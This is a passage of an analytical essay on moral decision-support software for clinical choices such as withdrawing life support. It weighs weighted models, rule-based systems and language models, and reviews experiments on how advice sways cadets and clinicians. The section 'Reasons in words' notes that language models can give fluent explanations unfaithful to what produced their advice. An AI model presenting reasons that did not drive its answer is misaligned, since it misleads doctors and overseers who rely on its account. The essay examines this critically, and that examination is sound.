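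The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that carries over and found some, but their first attempt, which used plain refusals, hardly carried over. They mainly used older models and acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations. Lindsey considered alignment training in general and took newer models into account, so that judgement is the safer assumption for a use that nobody has tested.

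Judging by these experiments, medical advice is such a use. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on advice about dilemmas, which sounds close to what Hans's doctors need, but they did so to improve the model's own conduct and did not measure whether people got better advice. A hospital would have to test that directly, on cases that include refusals by competent patients and demands for futile treatment.

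## What can be read off the model, and what users do with the advice

With most of the simpler designs, a hospital can look up how much a patient's refusal counts. It cannot do this with a language model, though it can test the model on sample cases. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can see what produced a recommendation, is a common argument for using the simpler designs when the stakes are high. The argument assumes that what people read in the model means what it appears to mean, and that reading it improves their decisions.

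### What each design shows

A weighted model, such as the Amsterdam life-support model, is a list of estimated weights. Each weight's standard error indicates how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range of plausible values. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports weights and standard errors for Australian cadets deciding whether to shoot a stranger. In one set of film clips, the weight for the stranger's clothing is −0.27 and its standard error is 0.15, so the range runs from about −0.56 to 0.02. This range includes zero, so clothing may not have mattered, yet the published table marks the weight as statistically significant at the 5% level. Readers can catch the discrepancy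 because the table gives both the weight and its standard error.

Readable weights also help people challenge a recommendation. Suppose Hans's daughter sees that the strongest influence against continuing is an entry stating that he would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable. She objects that he used to say he could live with a wheelchair. With his age entered as 55, correcting that entry raises the predicted share of doctors who would continue from 59% to 89%. If she disputes the weight instead, she can find out that it came from the choices of 36 clinicians in two hospitals.

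METHAD's users can see how active each named node is, and its developers can trace a bad answer to particular links. With the Andersons' learned rules, a clinician can see which condition the case met. If MedEthEx recommends accepting a refusal because the difference in autonomy reached 3, she knows the recommendation depends on her judgement that the refusal was fully autonomous.

Software with fixed rules can show which rule decided the case. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a hybrid tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults, which combines a model trained on patients' records with if-then rules based on national recommendations and interviews with an experienced clinician. One rule refers patients with several signs of other conditions to a senior psychiatrist, however high they score in the diagnostic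 interview. The tool gives a yes or no only when the rules and the trained model agree. A junior clinician who sees that the referral rule applied knows what the psychiatrist needs to look into.

### When a readable model misleads

A node may not measure what its name suggests to a reader. Hildt objects that METHAD can report autonomy as central to a recommendation without specifying what "autonomy" means in that case. In one published example, the node for following the patient's best interest had a value of almost 1, while autonomy was at about 0.2 and beneficence at about 0.1. Most readers would expect best interest and beneficence to rise and fall together. The best-interest node may represent the procedure of deciding by the patient's interests because nobody knows his wishes, rather than an amount of benefit. If so, a doctor who reads it as an amount would misunderstand the recommendation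 despite seeing every number.

Weights can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a hospital fits a model to its own records, in which age and frailty always rise together. The weights for age and frailty could be −2 and 0, −1 and −1, or 0 and −2. All three pairs fit the records equally well, because each lowers the score by 2 when both features rise by one step. A reader will conclude from the first pair that frailty does not matter, and from the last that age does not. Yet for a patient who is two steps older but no frailer, the three pairs lower the score by 4, 2 and 0 respectively.

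Perfect correlation is rare, but in ordinary regression a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the standard errors of their coefficients about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated. Hospital records have this problem, which designed vignettes like Amsterdam's avoid.

A readable model can also omit important considerations. Hildt notes that METHAD's questions cover quantities, such as the priority of a longer life over a better one, and tend to miss hopes, worries and fears. METHAD also follows a Western approach to medical ethics that emphasises individual consent and pays little attention to the family's role. Readers who inspect the weights will notice such gaps only if they already have in mind a consideration that should be included.

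### Reasons in words

A language model can generate a fluent prose explanation of its advice, which most people find easier to follow than a table of weights. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. The model's explanation may not be faithful, because it is more text from the same system and not a record of how the system works.

In one of the 2025 tests of DecisionFlow, the model recommended the lower-scoring of two strategies, so its written calculation cannot have determined the recommendation. The inconsistency that Kim and Ahn noted in 2026 raises a related problem, because a user who asks once sees a persuasive case for a verdict that might have been different on another run. Neither example shows how often a model's stated reasons differ from what produced its recommendation, but a user cannot tell from the text alone whether they do.

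Explanations added to other opaque models can have the same fault. Hildt discusses three neural networks that classify brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers who trained them used a second program to highlight the brain regions behind each classification. The highlighted regions overlapped only partly between the networks, and nobody knows whether the networks or the second program caused the differences. Doctors have to work out for themselves what a highlighted region means medically, and Hildt warns that they may wrongly assume the network used the region for the same reason they would.

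One way to check a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to. If a chatbot recommends withdrawing Hans's treatment and cites his advance directive, the hospital can delete the directive from the notes and ask again many times, because the answers vary. If the recommendation hardly changes, the directive was not the reason. A hospital could also give the language model a choice experiment like the one the Amsterdam doctors took, and estimate the weights behind its answers. Those weights would describe its behaviour on the constructed cases, but it might behave differently on a case with an unfamiliar feature.

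### A small transformer built for inspection

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a learned model small enough that its internal workings can be examined. It is a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, but with only 104,000 adjustable numbers instead of billions. They trained it on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare.

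The model takes structured descriptions rather than text. Each of the two possible outcomes is a list of 23 entries, mostly types of character such as man, doctor or criminal. Each entry gives the type, the number present and their group. This format reflects the developers' hypothesis that moral judgement comes down to who is affected, how many there are and which side they are on. The network compares the groups in two layers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one outcome. The estimate can depend on which group comes first, so Goel and colleagues run each case in both orders and average the results.

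The model correctly predicted 77% of choices in held-out scenarios, and larger versions reached at most 77.5%. The developers conclude that moral competence does not require a large model, but the test measures only how well the model predicts people's choices.

They then examined the model in four ways. In the first, they generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and estimated how the presence of each type of character changed the probability that the model favoured a group, allowing for group size. The largest effects were:

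| Type of character | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +12 |
| Baby in a pushchair | +11 |
| Girl | +9 |
| Boy | +8 |
| Homeless person | −4 |
| Cat | −5 |
| Elderly woman | −6 |
| Criminal | −10 |

A designer can see from the ranking that the model counts homelessness against people, and reject the model before anyone relies on it. But the ranking also puts an elderly woman below a cat, which is strange for a model that Goel and colleagues describe as biased towards humans over animals. The artificial scenarios may combine characters in ways that distort the averages. Before correcting the model, a designer would have to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the measurement.

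The second method identifies the parts of the network associated with each bias. The bias against criminals was associated mainly with the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals with the second. Goel and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the bias against criminals by adjusting one component of the first layer. They did not test this, and their measure is based on correlation, so it does not show that the adjustment would work.

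The third method did test cause and effect. The developers derived a weight for each type of character from the model's own choices and added up the weights in each group. They then found 45 of the 256 units in the second layer whose activity indicated which group had the higher total in 95% of cases. Although these units contained that information, the model did nearly as well without them. When the developers switched them off, the model's agreement with the totals fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

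A plain sum of weights gives the same answer as the transformer in 92.1% of 350,000 test cases, whereas always giving the more common answer would match it in 77.7%. Most of what the transformer does therefore fits in a short table that anyone could read without special probes. Goel and colleagues do not report how well the plain sum predicts people's choices, which would show whether the transformer's extra complexity is worth having.

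The fourth method explains single decisions by giving each entry a share of the relevance. For a choice between three men and three criminals, it gave the criminals 27%, the men only 1%, and male and female doctors 3% each, although the scenario contained no doctors. The technique has a mathematical basis, but a user who received this explanation would reasonably ask why it included doctors.

### Moral advice shifts choices in either direction

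People who use readable models tend to think they remain in control. *The Human in Command* (Yildiz, 2021), a master's thesis partly supervised by Councyl's co-founder Chorus, surveyed 11 users of BAIT at a consulting firm and two hospitals. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of about 3.85 to statements about, for example, keeping responsibility for their choices, tracing the advice to its weights and questioning it. They rated the importance of these things higher, at about 4.4. They were less sure that the software improved their team's skills, and most thought it would make new experts in their department harder to recognise. The invitations went to people who had taken part in the choice experiments behind the software, so the respondents knew it unusually well. The survey measured what users believed about their independence, which may differ from how the advice affects them.

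*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested the effect directly in an experiment with 62 American military cadets, who spent three months working with an assistant in a command simulation. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The option with the fewest deaths overall killed only civilians. The cadets chose an option, received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then received advice to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and chose a third time.

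After the first advice, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answers. They included 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the person. These proportions are almost the same, but with groups this small, the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. After the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again.

The researchers call this second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after being led away from them. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that many cadets followed whichever advice they had just received. About a third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and only one ended up protecting them less. Cadets who were returning to their own views would have stopped where they began. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because everyone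 received the two pieces of advice in the same order. Reversing the order for half the cadets would have made it possible to tell them apart.

Neither piece of advice contained a new fact, but the cadets' written reasons changed along with their answers. The share who mentioned reducing total deaths fell from 49% to 22%, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. No more than 8% of the explanations at either stage openly deferred to the adviser. Some cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet their group changed its answers as often as the other group. People's stated reasons, like a language model's, may not be what produced the answer, so a hospital should not rely on doctors' own reports of whether the software influenced them.

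Explaining the advice does not prevent this. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff presented advice with some explanatory context in nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Duty-based advice reliably moved people towards duty-based choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. In a second study, with 20 everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions. In both studies, advice from an AI had about as much influence as advice from a person. If people also follow selfish advice, their following moral advice is no evidence that it improves them.

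*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) supports the same point with an experiment using simulated drones. Adriana Salatino's team asked cadets to decide whether to attack enemies when there was a risk of collateral damage. The cadets decided without support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. The two AIs leaned in opposite directions and could not both be right about the same attack, so their influence alone does not show that either improved the cadets' judgement.

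### Advice that people can check

It is easier to tell whether advice helps when there is a standard to compare decisions with. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, had such a standard. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, they asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant sent each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Participants first worked alone and then tried three kinds of teamwork in random order:

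- The software showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a decision, and the participant decided.
- The participant assigned some patients to the software and decided about the rest.
- The participant gave instructions beforehand, and the software decided about every patient.

A medical expert judged that 54% of decisions across all rounds complied with a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines. Compliance was highest when people and software divided the patients, and next highest when the software advised. When the software decided alone, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. More simulated patients survived with advice or divided work than when people or software worked alone.

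This is the best evidence in these experiments that advice can improve decisions, but it has weaknesses. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Each condition had its own set of patients, and although the sets were similar, one may have been easier. A computer model determined who survived, and its developers do not claim that it is medically valid. The advice also came with statistics about earlier patients, so the benefit may have come from those statistics rather than the recommendation.

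Guideline compliance was an imperfect standard. Some participants broke the guidelines by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, to keep an intensive care bed free for someone in worse condition. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that this let participants follow the guidelines better across the whole group of patients. A tool that flagged each departure from the guidelines would have discouraged this sensible strategy.

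The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions reflected each participant's own values. They asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, then scored each decision from −1 (against those values) to +1 (in line with them). The averages were close to zero in every condition. Even the software that decided alone averaged −0.14, although the researchers had programmed it with each participant's stated values. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the way they asked about values. The software's score suggests that the scoring was faulty too, perhaps because a shortage of beds counted as a decision against someone's values. They call this measure "moral control", a name that also overstates what the score can show.

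People can also ignore advice. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short film clips each. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops, and the cadet watched through the sight of a remote gun and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision.

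Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned that labels could be wrong. They also describe the correct decisions in their clips as fairly obvious. Their own weights suggest otherwise for one of the two series, in which the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The constant in the sharper version of those clips is 0.84, and the weight for the object is −1.72, with the rifle coded as −1 and the camera as 1. If the model is an ordinary logit, the predicted probability of a correct decision, averaged over clothing and labels, is

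rifle: 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.84 + 1.72))) = 93%

camera: 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.84 − 1.72))) = 29%

The cadets apparently shot the person with a camera about 70% of the time, and 86% of the time in the less sharp version, although the correct decision was not to shoot. A correct label could have prevented a killing in these cases, but the cadets do not seem to have used it.

Ignoring the labels may have been reasonable, because the full set of scenarios contained as many wrong labels as correct ones, so following them would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin. The experiment tested an unreliable aid, and people may respond differently to one that is nearly always right. It also cannot rule out a moderate effect of the labels. In the sharper clips of the other series, the weight for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. That result is consistent with a true weight of zero,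 but also with a weight of 1.2, which would more than triple the odds of a correct decision compared with the average across the three label conditions.

Users can fail to act on advice even when it is good. Hildt describes a randomised trial of software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted staff to possible cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cases than the staff did, and did so faster, but staff who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than staff without them. Hildt thinks the staff may have hesitated because the software gave no reasons. Its many false alarms are another possible cause.

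If unexplained advice is easy to ignore, giving reasons might help users decide when to follow it, but it may also make bad advice more convincing. In a diagnosis study that Hildt cites, systematically biased AI models made doctors less accurate. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image did little to reduce this harm, perhaps because the doctors were not good at spotting the bias. Highlighted images are a poorer explanation than a table of weights, so this does not prove that readable weights would fail too.

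None of the experiments with cadets or pandemic patients compared a readable moral model with an unreadable one. Advice improved decisions in the pandemic simulation, where it came with relevant facts and there was a standard for judging the result. On moral questions without such a standard, advice changed people's choices, but there is no evidence that it improved them. Interpretability has so far been more useful to developers and critics, who have time to look for faults, than to the person deciding. A hospital could test whether seeing the model's weights helps doctors by giving them some deliberately bad recommendations in a simulation, with and without the weights shown, and counting how many they reject.

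### Who answers for the decision

Advice can also affect how responsible people feel for their decisions. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a second drone experiment, in which 36 cadets and officers in Brussels had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide whether to attack. After each decision they rated their responsibility from −100 (none) to 100 (full). The average was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. Time pressure also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8.

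These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and people still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, and they interpret the lower ratings as support for this. But for the number of attacks, they report only an effect of the type of situation. They do not report how often people followed the advice, which would be a more direct measure of reliance.

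In the earlier experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, participants scored lower on felt responsibility with both types of AI. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, rose in the morally difficult situations. The two measures evidently capture different things, so neither is enough to establish how responsible people felt.

In the triage simulation, participants reported less moral strain when the software made all the decisions, but they did not feel significantly less in control. People who feel in control of decisions they no longer make are poor safeguards against the software's mistakes. Relief from moral strain may help an exhausted doctor, but it can also lead her to hand over decisions she should make herself. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money with someone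 else and could choose to involve an AI. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference does not seem to arise simply because selfish people chose it. Involving the AI may have made keeping the money feel less blameworthy.

Feeling less responsible does not make anyone less responsible. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, distinguish causal, moral and legal responsibility, and argue that medical decision software spreads all three among more people. Developers, the company that sells the software, the hospital and the doctor may each contribute to a bad outcome. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Bleher and Braun think such gaps result from managing this spread badly and are therefore avoidable. Hospitals already divide responsibility.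 In Germany, the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the hospital's management for its staff and equipment, but a patient can also sue the attending doctor personally.

The opposite danger is that all the blame falls on one person. *Who is controlling whom?* argues that a human who has the final say in security decisions may become a "moral scapegoat" for the AI's mistakes. Requiring a doctor to approve each recommendation does not give her control if she has ten seconds to do it or expects to be punished for disagreeing.

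A readable design makes it possible to divide responsibility more fairly, because different people are responsible for different parts. If the Amsterdam model gave bad advice about Hans, an investigator could ask whether a doctor had entered the wrong age, whether the developers were wrong to assume that age has a linear effect, or whether the 36 clinicians gave age too much weight. With a language model, the investigator could check the notes and the instructions but could not confidently trace the error any further. The hospital would be responsible for choosing a tool with that limitation.

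To find out whether the advice changed a decision, the hospital also needs to know what the doctor thought before she saw it. The researchers could see that cadets changed their minds only because they had recorded the cadets' first answers. Hans's doctor could record her judgement in the same way, then read the advice and explain any change. She, his family and any later investigator could then see what the software had contributed, though this would not make her final decision right.

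## Why a model built for one domain does not carry over

A hospital that found the Amsterdam life-support model useful for patients like Hans might want to try it on the children's ward or in another country. The software would still produce percentages there, but they would reflect the setting in which the developers collected the doctors' choices: the features on the form, the options on offer, the experts who judged the cases, and the law and customs they worked under.

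### Changing one thing at a time

The patients in the Amsterdam vignettes were between 40 and 85. Suppose a doctor enters a ten-year-old whose other answers match Hans's. If the software accepts the entry, its straight line for age puts the child two steps below a 40-year-old, and it predicts that 97% of doctors would continue treatment, compared with 59% for Hans at 55. The prediction is far more extreme because the software extends the line to a child's age, although none of the 36 clinicians had judged a child. Other fields also fail for a child. Doctors use frailty scores mainly for older adults, and the single field for the values of the patient or family cannot show that a child and her parents disagree.

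With Hans's age entered as 70, the model predicts that 27% of doctors would continue treatment, 28% would choose a one-week trial and 45% would withdraw treatment. If another hospital forbids withdrawal in the first week, deleting that option from the formula leaves the other two in the same proportion, so the software predicts a nearly even split. A logit model always behaves this way, because the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the scores of those two options. Yet doctors who wanted to withdraw treatment would probably prefer a short trial to open-ended treatment. If they all chose the trial, 27% of doctors would continue treatment and 73% would choose the trial. The model also has no score for a new option, such as continuing without adding further treatments.

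Another group of doctors might give every criterion the same weight as the Amsterdam doctors did but be less willing to withdraw treatment in general. If that raised both of the model's constants by 1, the share choosing withdrawal for Hans at 70 would fall from 45% to 23%. A hospital could correct the model by collecting a modest number of new choices, since only the two constants have changed. If the weights differ too, as the weight for frailty did between Amsterdam's specialists and trainees, the hospital needs to run a new experiment.

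The law can make an accurate prediction useless. For example, the model predicts that 56% of doctors would withdraw treatment from a very frail 85-year-old who had one to five years to live before admission, might accept the expected disabilities and otherwise resembles Hans. Dutch law allows doctors to do this if they consider treatment futile. Where the law requires the family's consent, doctors could not act on the majority's view if the family objected, and the form has no field for an objection. The designers would have to add that field and a fixed rule, because adjusting the existing weights would not help.

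Moving to another kind of decision changes several of these things at once. For example, METHAD leaves out justice, so it could not start allocating organs no matter how many new cases its developers added.

### McDowell's case against moral codes

Designers can repair each of these faults by adding a field, an option or a rule, but the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) suggests that the repairs would never end. McDowell argues that someone who is merely inclined to be gentle with people's feelings will sometimes act wrongly, because another person's rights may matter more. A truly kind person must therefore be sensitive to rights as well as feelings. McDowell applies the same reasoning to every other virtue and concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single ability to recognise what a situation requires, rather than separate skills.

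McDowell finds it implausible that a good person's decisions follow by deduction from a general principle and the facts of the case, as they would if rules could express this ability. He argues that however subtle the rules are, the person who wrote them will eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically seems wrong to her, even though she has not changed her mind.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain how her judgements can be consistent if she is not following a rule. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he had written ruled this out. We expect people to write 1,002 because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell thinks moral consistency depends on a shared sense of this kind.

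This makes it credible that people can be consistent without a moral formula, but it does not show that no formula exists, since "add 2" is itself a formula. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) gives a more concrete reason for doubting moral codes, drawn partly from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Rules refer to features that can recur, but some of what matters between people is unique to their history together. Graff imagines a care robot whose patient refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should tell his family depends partly on how overbearing they are. A rule could require that the family be "appropriately concerned", but then someone has to codify appropriate concern, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else.

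McDowell also objects to weighing reasons against each other. He argues that when a courageous person stands firm, the situation silences the danger, making it no reason to run at all rather than a reason that is outweighed. Many ethicists would similarly say that the benefit of a treatment gives doctors no reason to force it on a competent patient who refuses it. In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit can still outweigh her refusal. A fixed rule on refusals imitates silencing, but only where the designers foresaw the need for it.

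### Reasons that change direction

Moral particularists go further than McDowell. The strongest form of their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that there are no defensible moral principles. The core of particularism is holism, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Jonathan Dancy has done most to defend this claim. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it if the aim is to protest against an unjust law.

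Holism conflicts directly with constant weights. The Amsterdam weight for life expectancy before admission is +0.487 per step, so a longer life expectancy favours continuing for every patient. For someone who faces decades in a condition he would find unacceptable, the extra years might count against it. Suppose that doctors' judgements, in invented numbers, correspond to these scores for continuing:

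| Life expectancy | Disabilities acceptable | Disabilities unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | −1 |
| Long | 2 | −2 |

Let *L* be 1 for a long life expectancy and *U* be 1 for unacceptable disabilities, with both 0 otherwise. The plain sum that comes closest to the table is

*V* = 1.5 + 0 × *L* − 3 × *U*

Life expectancy gets a weight of zero although it matters to every patient in the table, because its effects in the two columns cancel out. A weight near zero, such as the Amsterdam weight for length of stay, can therefore mean that a criterion is irrelevant or that it pushes different ways in different cases. An interaction term, which multiplies two features together, fits the table exactly:

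*V* = 1 + *L* − 2*U* − 2*LU*

A long life expectancy now has an effect of +1 for patients with acceptable disabilities and 1 − 2 = −1 for the others.

There are too many possible interaction terms to estimate them all. The Amsterdam model's 12 criteria form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The model has separate weights for continuing and for the one-week trial, so including every pair would add 132 weights to the existing 26 parameters. Including every group of three would add another 440. With groups of all sizes, the model would have 2 × 2¹² = 8,192 parameters, and the developers had 900 choices from which to estimate them. In practice, they would have to pick a few interactions that doctors or ethicists consider likely and test those.

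Philosophers dispute whether holism, the view that circumstances can reverse or cancel a moral reason, rules out general principles. The encyclopedia's longer entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), sets out the reply that it does not. The circumstances that change a reason may be limited in number and follow a pattern, so a sufficiently detailed rule could include them. Selim Berker adds that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine, it is hard to explain what it means for one of them to "count in favour" of an action. These replies show that holism alone does not rule out moral modelling, but holism does refute the assumption that a weight estimated in one setting will keep its size, or even its sign, in another.

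### Can learning get round the problem?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue against autonomous weapons on the grounds that morality cannot be codified. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) summarises their argument as saying that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, and since it cannot be, machines cannot exercise it.

The blog's main objection is to the first premise. It argues that programmers do not need to write down moral principles if a system can infer its own from examples. The Amsterdam model partly supports this, since nobody wrote a rule for weighing age against lung damage. But the doctors and developers wrote the list of criteria, so learning the weights removed only part of the need for a written moral code.

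Graff accepts that a neural network can also learn which features to use, but doubts that it will learn the right ones. In another of his examples, a robot learns to stop a patient who must avoid gluten from ordering bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot blocks that too, because it learned to recognize bread without learning why the patient had to avoid it. People usually see the point of such a rule, which Graff attributes to their shared biology and upbringing. He also notes that a teacher can explain to a person why an act was wrong, whereas a network receives only labels. This is no longer true of language models, which developers now also train on written reasons, but it still holds for models trained only on choices.

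Graff's objection to hybrids is too broad, and it has more force against a hybrid meant to handle every moral question than against one with a narrow rule. Graff thinks hybrids inherit the problems of both rules and learning. If rules constrain the learned part, the system is as rigid as the rules, and if the learned part can override them, it is as unreliable as the learning. But a single rule about competent refusals makes a system rigid only about refusals, where its designers want rigidity.

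Purves and colleagues concede that an autonomous weapon might make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier, such as misidentifying a target, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. In the blog's hypothetical example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues reply that the ethics of war requires fighters to act for the right moral reasons, which a machine cannot do. This objection matters less for a machine that advises a doctor, because the doctor can act for the right reasons herself.

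### Whose dilemma it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) also objects to moral advice from machines. He describes a decision much like the one about Hans. Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If doctors make every effort to save him, he will probably live another ten years at a reduced quality of life. Otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

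Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow for consulting an app about his moral dilemma, though they would not think this of a man who uses one to calculate his mortgage or leaves engine trouble to a good mechanic. Anyone competent could solve those problems for him, but Adam must resolve his dilemma himself, and any remorse he later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's calculations. Moral advice also depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can speak with an authority that comes from her life, while the same words would be banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks its advice can help only in the way a book's can.

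Much of what is wrong with Adam is that he obeys without thinking, which would be just as unwise if he were obeying a priest. Sparrow accepts that facts and new ways of framing a problem can help, whatever their source. The BAIT software provides such information when it reports how many doctors would probably choose each option. His argument is therefore much stronger against letting a machine decide than against consulting one.

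A model built for doctors also does not automatically carry over to families, even when the patient is the same. The Amsterdam clinicians answered as doctors deciding about a stranger. If Hans's daughter used the software, every entry on the form might be the same, but she would be deciding about her father. A promise she once made him could matter a great deal, and no doctor in the experiment had made one.

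### When a narrow domain is regular enough

Graff thinks such systems could still work where designers can list nearly all the relevant features and state without exceptions how each one matters. He suggests two rough tests. The decision should be a public one, made on behalf of an institution, and people should not want officials to use personal discretion in making it. His example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use formal checklists or decision trees, partly so that the outcome does not depend on which health worker is on duty.

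Kidney exchange passes both tests fairly well, but withdrawing life support does not, since most families would want the doctor to consider their particular circumstances. Public decisions can fail the second test too. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had made simple administrative errors. Graff cites several politicians and journalists who concluded that officials relied too heavily on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases.

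An adviser can be acceptable in a domain that fails these tests if the doctor keeps her discretion and uses it. Wagner (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why care resists coding*, that medical AI that deals with patients may be defensible when it supports clinicians who remain answerable for interpreting the patient's needs, but not when it replaces them in the relationship.

People also fail outside their experience. An intensivist who has treated only adults may judge a child's case badly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who regard moral wisdom as a skill accept that it can fail in utterly new circumstances. Graff replies that others can correct a person by pointing out what she missed, and can tell from her response whether she has understood. The intensivist may also recognise that she lacks the relevant experience and call a paediatrician.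 Software would be safer if it could likewise recognise unfamiliar cases and refer them to a specialist.

### Declining to advise

A simple safeguard is a range check, which would reject the ten-year-old because no patient in the vignettes is under 40. Software can also measure how far a new patient is from the nearest training case. Or developers can fit the model many times, each time leaving out some of the doctors, and withhold advice when the versions disagree widely. This last method could fail for the child, because every version would assume that age has a straight-line effect and they might all agree on a wrong answer.

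The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has relevant evidence for a case. If the software withheld advice whenever no option reached 60%, it would give none about Hans, whose top option reached 55%, even though it has relevant evidence for him. It would still give advice about the child, whose top option reached 97%.

None of these checks can detect a fact that the form omits, such as the journey of Hans's son. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. Designers could add this clause to the form by asking whether anything else matters in this case. If the doctor mentions the son, the software would either withhold the percentages or show them with a warning that they don't account for him.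 This works only if the doctor notices that the son matters, so it relies on moral sensitivity in the human sense.

The tests described earlier scored BAIT, REV, METHAD and GenEth on their answers, not on whether they could recognise an unfamiliar case. The nearest working example of this ability is the diagnostic tool for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that Hildt describes, which withholds an answer when its two components disagree. But it makes diagnoses, not moral recommendations, and its components can agree about a case that neither was designed for.

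A test of whether software declines the right cases should measure how often it advises on cases outside its domain and how often it declines cases within it. Suppose that ten of 100 cases lie outside the domain, and the software declines eight of those and nine of the 90 ordinary ones. Doctors would receive advice on 83 cases, including two for which it was unsuitable. A stricter setting might catch those two but would leave more doctors without help. This is usually acceptable when the software only advises, because doctors can decide as they did before the hospital bought it, but a driverless car in the middle of an emergency has no such fallback.

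### Narrow models and general ones

A general model avoids some of these refusals by taking more into account. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) analyses the work this requires. It defines the breadth of a moral problem as the number of parties represented plus the number of direct influences between them. Five people who all affect one another give a breadth of 5 + 20 = 25, and ten give 10 + 90 = 100. Depth is how many steps ahead the reasoner follows the consequences. The work grows with both, so a reasoner with limited resources that considers more people must follow the consequences fewer steps ahead.

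General models suit the aim of having AI systems extend their moral reasoning as their computing capacity grows. In a hospital, however, expert time is usually scarcer than computing, and narrow models use it more predictably. The Amsterdam form allows few enough combinations for an ordinary computer to run the model on all of them. The developers could list every combination in which the patient might accept the expected disabilities but the model favours withdrawal, and ask an ethics committee to review the pattern. They could not do this for a language model that reads doctors' notes, because nobody can list every note a doctor might write.

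Both narrow and general models have drawbacks in upkeep. A hospital that wanted narrow models for ten kinds of decision might need ten experiments the size of the Amsterdam one, or about 9,000 judgements, and would have to repeat one whenever a new treatment or law changed the options. But updating one model would not affect the other nine. A new version of a general model could change its advice on all ten kinds of decision, so the hospital would have to retest it on all of them.

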